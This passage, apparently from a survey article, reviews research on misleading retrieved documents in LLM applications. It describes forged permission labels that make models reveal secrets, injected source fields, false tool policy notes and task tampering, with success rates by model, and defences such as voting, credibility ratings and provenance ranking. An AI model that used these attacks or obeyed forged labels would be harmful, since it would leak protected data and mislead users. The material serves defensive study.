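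The false sentence was also unusually direct. It named the answer, and a model might reasonably take that as a hint from the user. When Zhu and colleagues put the false answer in a short passage, GPT-5.5 adopted it 39.4% of the time under the label "Reference", 29.8% with no label and 23.2% under "Example". On arithmetic problems, where the model had to work out the answer, it never adopted the result of a misleading earlier solution.

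Further tests put one label inside another. GPT-5.5 adopted 82.6% of the false answers labelled "Reference", but only 28.2% when the application-style label "Example" enclosed the whole sentence, "Reference" included. The outer label therefore limited the effect of the inner one. That could help the pump maker, whose software writes the outer labels, but a forger would try to make the outer section appear to have ended. Zhu and colleagues don't consider labels a sufficient defence.

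Models may also ignore some labels, in which case forging them would achieve nothing. *Metadata, Structure, or Strategy?* (2026) reports that models used provenance metadata in 0% of cases unprompted and 3% when prompted.

### Documents that grant their own permission

Some labels state what a model may do with a document. In *Document-Authored Control-Signal Impersonation*, Zhu (2026) tested whether an outsider can forge these labels without giving any command. The documents contained a dummy password or access key, which the system's instructions barred the model from revealing. The user asked for the exact line that held it. In the attack, the document also included text that imitated a label, such as one marking it as an official note or as approved for quotation.

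The measure was how often the model disclosed the secret, so the results don't show how often it would believe a false fact. Each attack had a baseline with the same model, request and secret but no forged label, and most conditions had 200 samples. The table's middle columns give average disclosure rates in the main comparison, and the last two columns come from a separate test in which a search program supplied the documents.

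| Model | Forged labels | Injected commands | Search test, no forged label | Search test, most effective label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.2% | 0.1% | 0% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Low | 5.0% | 13.3% | 0% | 17.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 20.5% | 30.0% | 0% | 47.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 87.5% | 85.1% | 87.0% | 98.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89.3% | 85.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 96.7% | 72.8% | 90.0% | 93.5% |

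GLM-4.7's 96.7%, though the highest rate, is weak evidence about the effect of forged labels. Without a forged label, the model disclosed the secret 90.0% of the time in the search test and 99.0% of the time in a simpler test with no search program, so an attack could add little. GLM-4.7 evidently failed to follow the instruction to keep the secret, with or without an attacker. The clearest evidence comes from DeepSeek V4 Pro, which disclosed nothing in the search test until the forged label appeared.

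The label's meaning also mattered. In a further test, Qwen3.5 disclosed the secret in 68.0% of cases without a forged label and in 91.5% with one that permitted disclosure. The rate was 69.0% with a nonsense label and 67.0% with one that forbade quotation, so extra text beside the secret alone doesn't explain the increase.

Zhu then moved the same claim of authority to different places.

| Where the claim stood | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro Low |
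|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0% | 0% |
| In the system's own text | 15.0% | 87.0% |
| In the document, as a label | 25.0% | 0% |
| In the document, as a quotation | 0% | 0% |
| In the document, with a rule that its labels are only data | 0.5% | 0% |

Gemini acted on the claim only when it came from the system, as a developer would want. DeepSeek V4 Pro disclosed the secret more often when the claim came from the document. The same claim did nothing as a quotation, so its wording alone can't explain the effect. Gemini's resistance is less certain than its column of zeros suggests. In two apparently similar tests with a standard retrieval framework, forged labels led it to disclose the secret 0% of the time in one and 22.5–29.0% in the other.

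The rule in the last row explicitly separates the system's labels from the document's. A general warning was less reliable. It lowered DeepSeek V4 Pro's average disclosure rate from 20.7% to 13.2% but raised Qwen3.5's from 85.4% to 93.5%, perhaps by drawing attention to the secret. Even with the explicit rule, GLM-4.7 disclosed the secret 91.5% of the time in the search test. Replacing the secret with a placeholder before it reached the prompt prevented disclosure in both models Zhu tried.

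Forged labels also contain few of the words that detectors look for. A detector based on a DeepSeek model flagged 72.9% of the injected commands but only 2.0% of the forged labels. One based on Gemini flagged 100% of the commands and 68.2% of the labels.

### When the field itself belongs to the attacker

The pump maker's application fills in the source field, but other systems copy the source from an outside data supplier, so an attacker doesn't need to imitate the field. Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran (2026), in *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents*, examined a program that adjusts electricity generation and a language model that explains the program's actions to the operator. Each measurement of demand came with a text field naming its source, and the attacker controlled only that field.

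The paper tests five kinds of injected instruction in the field on GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and a Gemini model. Instructions to reveal earlier parts of the prompt succeeded on all three, and the others had mixed results. Because the injected text contained commands rather than false names, the test doesn't show how a model treats a source that is merely wrong. The evidence is also thin, since the paper gives no usable trial counts and its table and figure disagree about some results.

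In a separate experiment, Raval and colleagues altered the measurements themselves, adding 600 megawatts to each for ten consecutive steps. None of the 30 explanations from the three models mentioned anything unusual. But the false readings were only about 1% above the true ones, and the prompt asked for a short explanation of practical effects, "not the math". A test with larger errors would be needed to tell whether the models could notice a false reading at all.

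A developer would have even more reason to trust a note that arrives in a tool's own output. *Assertion-Conditioned Compliance* (Waqas, Golthi et al., 2025) attached false policy notes to tool results, as an outdated and poorly maintained tool might. Each note gave a rule that pointed the model to a function that did something the user hadn't asked for. The 11 models tested used that function in an average of 27.8% of 197 tasks, from 17.3% for Watt Tool 8B to 41.1% for Qwen3 32B.

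For comparison, false claims by the user led the models to the wrong function in 36.3% of cases when the user sounded confident and 27.7% when the user sounded unsure. So these models gave a tool's policy note no more weight than an uncertain remark from a user.

The 27.8% is hard to interpret. The note appeared only if the model had first used a particular tool, but the rate seems to count all 197 tasks, which would make it too low. On the other hand, some models might have used the wrong function even without the note, and the main results don't give that rate.

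The usual score for these tasks also hid part of the effect because it depends only on the system's final state. Models still used the wrong function in 14.5% of the tasks they completed correctly both with and without the note, and in 57.1% of the tasks they completed correctly only without it.

### Claims about matters that the source can't decide

A false rule can influence an agent without imitating the application's own text. Suppose a buyer asks for a refund on a damaged item. The platform's records authorise $899.99, but the buyer's evidence cites an invented policy that raises the sum to $1,074.99. The agent is still working on the refund it was asked to settle. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of attack task tampering. It defines an attack as a source trying to influence a decision it has no authority to make, however the text is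 worded.

Their benchmark has 90 such cases, set in an office, a software project and an online marketplace. In each, the user's request settles the disputed point or names the record that does. The researchers wrote several texts aimed at the same harmful result, each with a different reason for the agent to act. The table shows average success rates on five models, with no defence and with DRIFT's isolator, which uses a language model to remove text that conflicts with the user's request.

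| What the planted text does in the refund case | No defence | With the isolator |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for the larger refund | 15.0% | 2.4% |
| Invents a rule that adds repair costs | 21.2% | 5.4% |
| Warns that a smaller refund will have bad consequences | 13.7% | 2.7% |
| Claims that the system can't process a smaller refund | 19.0% | 3.9% |
| Claims that the recorded sum leaves out repairs | 12.4% | 9.5% |
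| States that the larger sum is the authorised one | 18.6% | 12.1% |

The isolator removed most of the open requests but missed most of the false statements about the recorded sum. The models showed the same bias when they resisted on their own. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted an open request, it identified the text as manipulation 69.2% of the time, and it did so least often for false statements about the facts.

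Overall, the attacks succeeded in 17.0% of cases with no defence, well below the 49.1% for forged data on GPT-5.2. The two figures come from different models and tasks, but the user's request also named a source that these models could check. When GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 visibly resisted, they cited that source in about 99% of cases.

Policies on which tools an agent may use gave little protection, since refunding the wrong amount requires the same tool as refunding the right one. Progent left the attack success rate at 15.4%. CaMeL cut it to 1.3%, but the agents then completed only 13.3% of ordinary tasks, compared with 95.3% without it. This is a larger drop than Choi and colleagues found, perhaps because so many of these tasks depend on details in outsiders' messages.

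Whether a source has authority depends partly on the question. If the user asks only why the buyer wants a refund, the buyer is the right source, so Zhang and colleagues class a lie in the answer as misinformation, not injection. By that standard, the pump maker's assistant could reject a forged "reviewed" but not the seal's outdated 120 °C temperature limit, because the supplier is a proper source for that figure.

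## Defences that check claims and track where text came from

The pump maker's assistant has to rely on suppliers' sheets, so it can't reject them all. To reject only the false ones, it needs information that the supplier doesn't control, which training against injected instructions doesn't provide. That information could come from the model's own knowledge, evidence from outside the company, the other records, or the application's note of where each sheet came from.

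### Comparing a document with what the model knows

A model that knows the boiling point of ethanol has what it needs to reject a sheet that gives 92 °C. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, call the desired behaviour situated faithfulness, meaning that the model answers correctly whether the document is true or false. They asked each question once with a true document and once with a false one, and averaged the two accuracies:

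$$\mathrm{SF} = \frac{\mathrm{Acc}_t + \mathrm{Acc}_f}{2}$$

They tried several ways of choosing between the model's answer and the document's. The simplest is to warn the model in the prompt that the document may be wrong and to put the document after the question, an order that makes the model rely more on its memory. In a longer procedure, the model answers once from memory and once from the document. It then reasons about which facts support its answer from memory, checks the document against those facts, and picks one of the two answers. Another method is a fixed rule that keeps the model's own answer whenever its confidence is above a threshold such as 0.5.

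Llama 3 8B was poor at this kind of reasoning, so Huang and colleagues trained it. When the model's answer was wrong, they gave it a true document and asked it to explain why the document was right. They then told it, falsely, that the document was wrong and asked it to defend its answer. When its answer was right, they used a false document and again collected one explanation for each side. Training made the model prefer the explanation that led to the correct answer.

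In one example, the question was which city Richard Daley led as mayor for 21 years. Before training, the model correctly recalled Daley's years in Chicago but still chose Philadelphia, because the false document described a term there in detail. After training, it answered Chicago.

The table gives accuracy averaged over six sets of questions.

| Model and method | True document | False document |
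|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, ordinary prompt | 93% | 10% |
| GPT-4o mini, warning | 92% | 46% |
| GPT-4o mini, reasoned comparison | 87% | 52% |
| Llama 3 8B, ordinary prompt | 92% | 10% |
| Llama 3 8B, reasoned comparison | 80% | 27% |
| Llama 3 8B, confidence threshold | 74% | 43% |
| Llama 3 8B, reasoned comparison after training | 82% | 42% |

The ordinary prompt told the models to use the document, so the 10% partly reflects instruction-following, as on FaithEval. Even so, adding a warning and changing the order recovered many of GPT-4o mini's correct answers with almost no extra effort.

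Half the documents in this test were false, which favours the defences. On GPT-4o mini, the reasoned comparison lowered accuracy by 6 points on true documents and raised it by 42 on false ones. It would therefore lower overall accuracy in any collection where fewer than about 13% of the documents are false. For the warning, that threshold is about 4.5%. A company with mostly accurate records might still accept the lower accuracy if a planted falsehood does more harm than an ordinary mistake.

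If a document is false, the right answer has to come from the model's memory, and reasoning cannot supply a fact the model never learned. Accuracy on false documents can therefore hardly exceed accuracy with no document. With no document, GPT-4o mini averaged 59% overall but only 20% on questions from ClashEval. When it was given false documents on the ClashEval questions, the reasoned comparison scored 17% and the warning scored 25%. The warning's score was slightly above 20%, perhaps because some false documents contained clues to the truth.

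The method could therefore protect the assistant's answer about ethanol, but not its answer about the seal, because the seal's safe temperature presumably wasn't in the model's training data. It also deals only with false statements. It can't identify a false date or author, though these matter less when the model answers from memory, and an injected instruction gives it no answer to compare.

### Looking for evidence elsewhere

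If the model doesn't know a fact, the application can look for evidence outside its own records. Schlichtkrull measured how much such evidence helps once a model has it. The model was given a user's task and a document it had supposedly found, and had to decide whether to pass the document on to the user. All 60 documents were misleading, with ten each on charity, finance, healthcare, law, politics and useless products. One advertised an investment fund with steady returns of 8–12% a month.

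Schlichtkrull gave 19 models the document alone, with a sentence refuting it, with a critical description of its source, and with both. The table shows how often the models passed the document on.

| Added information | Average | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 61.7% | 98.3% |
| Fact-check | 39% | 3.3% | 76.7% |
| Source warning | 15% | 0% | 50.0% |
| Both | 5% | 0% | 31.7% |

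With both checks, only Cohere's Command R+ still passed on more than 10% of the documents. Every model responded more strongly to the source warning than to the fact-check. This may be partly because the models could only answer yes or no, and a refuted claim can be worth reporting alongside its refutation.

General advice to be sceptical did less. The published instructions for xAI's Grok include advice not to "blindly trust sources". With those instructions, Grok 3 passed on 65.0% of the documents, compared with 91.7% under a generic prompt. But the rate was still only 70.0% when Schlichtkrull removed the sceptical lines, so most of the improvement came from the rest of the instructions. The sceptical lines helped more when the model also had a fact-check to act on, lowering the rate from about 34% to 23%.

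Schlichtkrull supplied a correct fact-check and a correct warning for every document, so the experiment didn't test the harder part of the job, which is finding evidence and judging whether it is sound. According to Schlichtkrull, the best automatic fact-checkers of the time were correct on 60–65% of real claims. Attackers can also plant false evidence in the sources that fact-checkers search, and each search takes time and money. Schlichtkrull therefore suggests checking the most important claims first and starting with databases of published fact-checks, because false claims often recur. These databases make sense for viral rumours, but they are unlikely to cover a claim about the temperature limit of an industrial seal.

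The experiment does not show how much true information these defences would lead a model to reject. All 60 documents were misleading, so a model that refused everything would have scored perfectly, and Llama 3.1 8B, which did best with a fact-check alone, belongs to a family that Schlichtkrull describes as generally cautious. The experiment also did not include a false warning about an honest source. Zendel and colleagues' invented hazard reviews, which led models to rule out real companies, suggest that such a warning could do a lot of damage.

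A fact-check addresses false statements. A source check could also expose false metadata if it starts from the application's record of where the file came from. Starting from the author field would mean checking whichever author the supplier chose to name.

### Letting each document vote

When several documents answer the same question, the true ones are evidence against the false one. But when they share a prompt, the false document can also change how the model reads the others, for instance by calling them outdated. RobustRAG, the system presented in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), prevents this by having the model answer the question separately from each document, or each small group of documents, and then combining the answers.

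Suppose the assistant retrieves five sheets about ethanol and takes a simple vote.

| Sheets that lead to 78 °C | Sheets that lead to 92 °C | Sheets with no answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 78 °C wins |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 78 °C wins |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | tie |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 92 °C wins |

Each sheet affects only one vote, whatever the supplier writes in it. The correct answer is therefore certain to win if its lead among the genuine sheets is larger than the number of false sheets. With two false sheets and three genuine ones that all give 78 °C, the lead is three, so the correct answer wins. If one genuine sheet doesn't mention the boiling point, the lead is two, and the supplier can force a tie.

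Votes are harder to count when answers are free text, because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words. RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each one. It keeps the keywords that appear in enough answers, then has the model answer the question again using only those keywords, without the documents. For longer texts, it instead adds up the probabilities that the separate runs give to each possible next token. If no token has a clear lead, it uses the one the model would have chosen with no documents.

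Xiang and colleagues can compute the guarantee for each question by checking every set of keywords that an attacker could cause the system to keep. On RealtimeQA, a set of news quiz questions, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly without an attack, and ordinary RAG answered 69%. For 38% of the questions, they could prove that the answer would stay correct under any attack within the limit they set. They focused on cases with one false passage among ten.

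Real attacks did much less damage than the worst case. PoisonedRAG and injected instructions succeeded more than 90% of the time against ordinary RAG, but only about 10% of the time against RobustRAG. Separation works against both because a false statement or an instruction in one document can affect only the answer drawn from that document. The tests used Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5, but the guarantee for a vote depends on counting, so it would be the same for a newer model.

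The guarantee holds only if useful genuine documents outnumber false ones. An attacker can overturn that majority by uploading more copies of a false document, or by writing passages that push the genuine ones out of the search results, as Wu and Saxena's passages did. The guarantee also fails when a supplier is the only source for its own product, because there are no other votes.

Voting can also suppress a true correction. If four old sheets put the seal's limit at 120 °C and one new sheet lowers it to 90 °C, the vote returns 120. Xiang and colleagues deliberately ignore dates because attackers can falsify them, so their method can't use a genuine date to favour the new sheet. Separation also fails when the answer is spread over several documents, for example if one sheet names the seal in a pump and another gives that seal's limit. Putting more documents in each group reduces this problem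 but leaves fewer votes. Accuracy didn't fall on RealtimeQA, perhaps because one article is usually enough to answer a quiz question.

*CrEst* (2025) estimates each document's credibility from how closely its meaning matches that of the others, so nobody has to rate the sources by hand. But several copies of a false sheet would also match one another, so this method could rate them as credible.

### Rating the sources

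Ratings could let one reliable document outweigh several unreliable ones. In credibility-aware generation, which Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, introduced, the application labels each document as high, medium or low in credibility before the model reads it. In their tests, the rating combined relevance to the question $R$ and the reliability of the source $S$, each on a scale from 1 to 3, with the document's age $T$:

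$$\mathrm{Cred} = \min\big(\max(R - \lfloor T/\theta \rfloor,\ 1),\ S\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is the age at which a document loses one level, and the brackets mean rounding down. If $\theta$ is two years, a highly relevant sheet that is five years old falls from 3 to 1. Falsely dating the sheet to this year would keep it at 3. The source's rating limits this effect, since a sheet from a portal that the company rates at 2 can't score higher than 2.

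Models without special training used the labels inconsistently. Pan and colleagues tested them on news questions with four possible answers, where three quarters of the articles were fake. Labels raised ChatGPT's accuracy from 23.1% to 40.8% but lowered Llama 2 70B's from 43.0% to 27.9%. They also trained a version of Mistral 7B on about 15,000 labelled examples. It scored 61.3%, compared with 31.5% for the ordinary version with the same labels. The training labels reflected only how well a document matched the question, so the model had learned to use labels more generally. But the test labels were always correct, since every fake article was rated low for its source and every real one was rated high.

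In *CrAM*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) use the documents' credibility scores to adjust the model's attention, without retraining it. They first use about 100 questions to find the attention heads that contribute most to false answers. While the model answers, they reduce those heads' attention to documents with low scores. They tested this with four true documents and one false one, using scores that GPT-3.5 had assigned. The table shows accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions.

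| Model | True documents only | False one added | Scores stated in the prompt | Low-scoring documents removed | Attention reduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 7B | 55.3% | 25.0% | 29.7% | 49.5% | 52.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 62.5% | 28.0% | 20.5% | 54.4% | 56.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 64.3% | 36.8% | 49.5% | 57.7% | 62.2% |

Reducing attention worked best, but removing low-scoring documents came within five points. Removal does worse when the scorer gives a true document a low score. A false document can also contain something useful. On another set of questions, with perfect scores, Llama 3 did better with the false document and reduced attention (36.9%) than with the true documents alone (33.1%). Deng and colleagues suspect that the false documents gave the model a clue by naming the correct answer in order to deny it.

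Their method can make the chosen heads ignore a good document, because it rescales the scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Three good documents with scores of 7, 9 and 10 would get weights of 0, 0.67 and 1. The main tests always included a false document, so they don't measure this problem. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which a company that rents a model usually doesn't have.

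Real sources are harder to rate than test documents. *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, by Ge, Wu and colleagues, presents CONFACT, a 2025 dataset of 611 claims for which a web search returned both supporting and refuting pages. In one case, Iran's Mehr News Agency repeated a report that the footballer Paul Pogba had quit the French national team, while the BBC reported that he was taking legal action over it. The researchers took descriptions of the sources from the website Media Bias/Fact Check and used them at different stages.

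Adding the descriptions to the final prompt raised accuracy by 0.7 to 2.8 percentage points across three models and two sets of claims. Filtering out unreliable sources before the search results reached the prompt changed accuracy by less than a point. Adding a credibility score to each passage's relevance score lowered accuracy by 2.4 to 3.8 points, because the most reliable sources don't always have the evidence that settles a claim. The paper's text mentions a ten-point gain for Llama 3.1 on the F1 score, which gives equal weight to true and false claims, but its results table shows a gain of about three points at most for the same kind of prompt.

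Majority voting reached about 80% accuracy, roughly what always answering "no" would have scored (79.5%), since 486 of the 611 claims were false. Its F1 score was 46, compared with 66 for Llama 3.1 and 71 for Mistral when they answered directly from all the passages. When most of the evidence for a true claim was misleading, voting labelled the claim false.

Credibility ratings help against false statements from sources with a poor record. They can't catch an occasional lie from a reliable source, and an attacker can exploit them by falsifying a date or a source. They aren't a defence against injected instructions, although a model that gives less weight to a document may also be less likely to follow instructions in it.

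### Ranking memories by their origin

An application can record where a text came from without judging the source's reputation. Such a record, kept by the application instead of stated in the text, is called provenance. Random field names help a model distinguish this record from a forged field, but the application still has to decide what to do with outside text.

In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) tested one defence on Aegis, a memory system for AI agents made by the author's own company. Aegis stores past conversations and retrieves the relevant ones later. It screens every new memory for attacks and favours memories from trusted channels when it ranks search results. Karunanidhi took 120 questions from LongMemEval, a benchmark of long chat histories, and added three false memories for each, such as one in which the user has 15 Spotify playlists instead of the true 20.

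The 360 false memories made up 1.2% of the collection. They lowered accuracy from 85.0% to 30.0%, and the screening rejected none of them. In a separate test, the same screening caught 83.2% of injected instructions and wrongly flagged 3.5% of harmless texts with suspicious wording. The paper's abstract pairs the 83.2% with a false-alarm rate of 1.5%, which comes from a different version that caught 62.0%. Karunanidhi argues that a better screener wouldn't solve the problem, because a false memory has the same form as a true one, and a program that checks only the text generally can't tell them apart.

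The ranking was the remaining defence. Aegis adds up several scores for each memory, including its similarity to the question, with weight $w_s$, and the trust level of its channel, with weight $w_t$. An internal memory has a trust level of 0.7 and an untrusted one has 0. If the other scores are equal, an untrusted memory ranks higher when its advantage in similarity is greater than

$$\frac{0.7\,w_t}{w_s}$$

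With the product's original weights, 0.15 and 0.60, this threshold was 0.175. The false memories used the wording of the questions, which gave them an advantage of about 0.32, well above the threshold. Karunanidhi then changed the weights to 0.35 and 0.45, which raised the threshold to 0.544. The table shows the accuracy in three collections.

| Collection | Trust ignored | Original weights | Raised trust weight |
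|---|---|---|---|
| True memories trusted, false ones untrusted | 30.0% | 31.7% | 47.5% |
| The same, but some harmless memories untrusted | 31.7% | not tested | 70.0% |
| No false memories, but the true answers untrusted | 85.8% | not tested | 4.2% |

The original setting made no significant difference. The raised setting helped against the attack, but it worked by excluding almost everything untrusted. In the second collection, the harmless memories contained no answers, so losing them only removed distractions. In the third collection, the search never returned the memories that contained the answers, and the agent mostly replied that it didn't know.

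Karunanidhi concludes that no weight would work, since one large enough to stop a well-worded falsehood would also shut out true memories from the same channel. That conclusion rests on an argument about typical similarity scores and on only two settings. The third collection is also an extreme case, because all the useful information came from outside. The pump maker's case is close to that extreme, though, because suppliers' sheets are the main evidence about suppliers' products, and a heavy penalty could rank them below the company's own documents on every question.

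Provenance ranking doesn't depend on what a text contains, so in principle it works against injected instructions as well as false statements. A false date or author doesn't affect the ranking either, provided the application assigns the trust level from the channel the text arrived through. That level can still become wrong later, for example if an agent summarises an untrusted page and saves the summary as its own trusted note. Strict data-flow tracking would carry the page's origin over to the summary, but Choi and colleagues found that it greatly impairs ordinary tasks.

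Karunanidhi proposes replacing the penalty with a limit on how much of the prompt untrusted text can fill, but hasn't built or tested one. A limit would leave room for suppliers' sheets without letting them crowd out the rest of the prompt. It wouldn't help the assistant choose between the seal's old sheet and the corrected one, because both came from the same supplier through the same portal.
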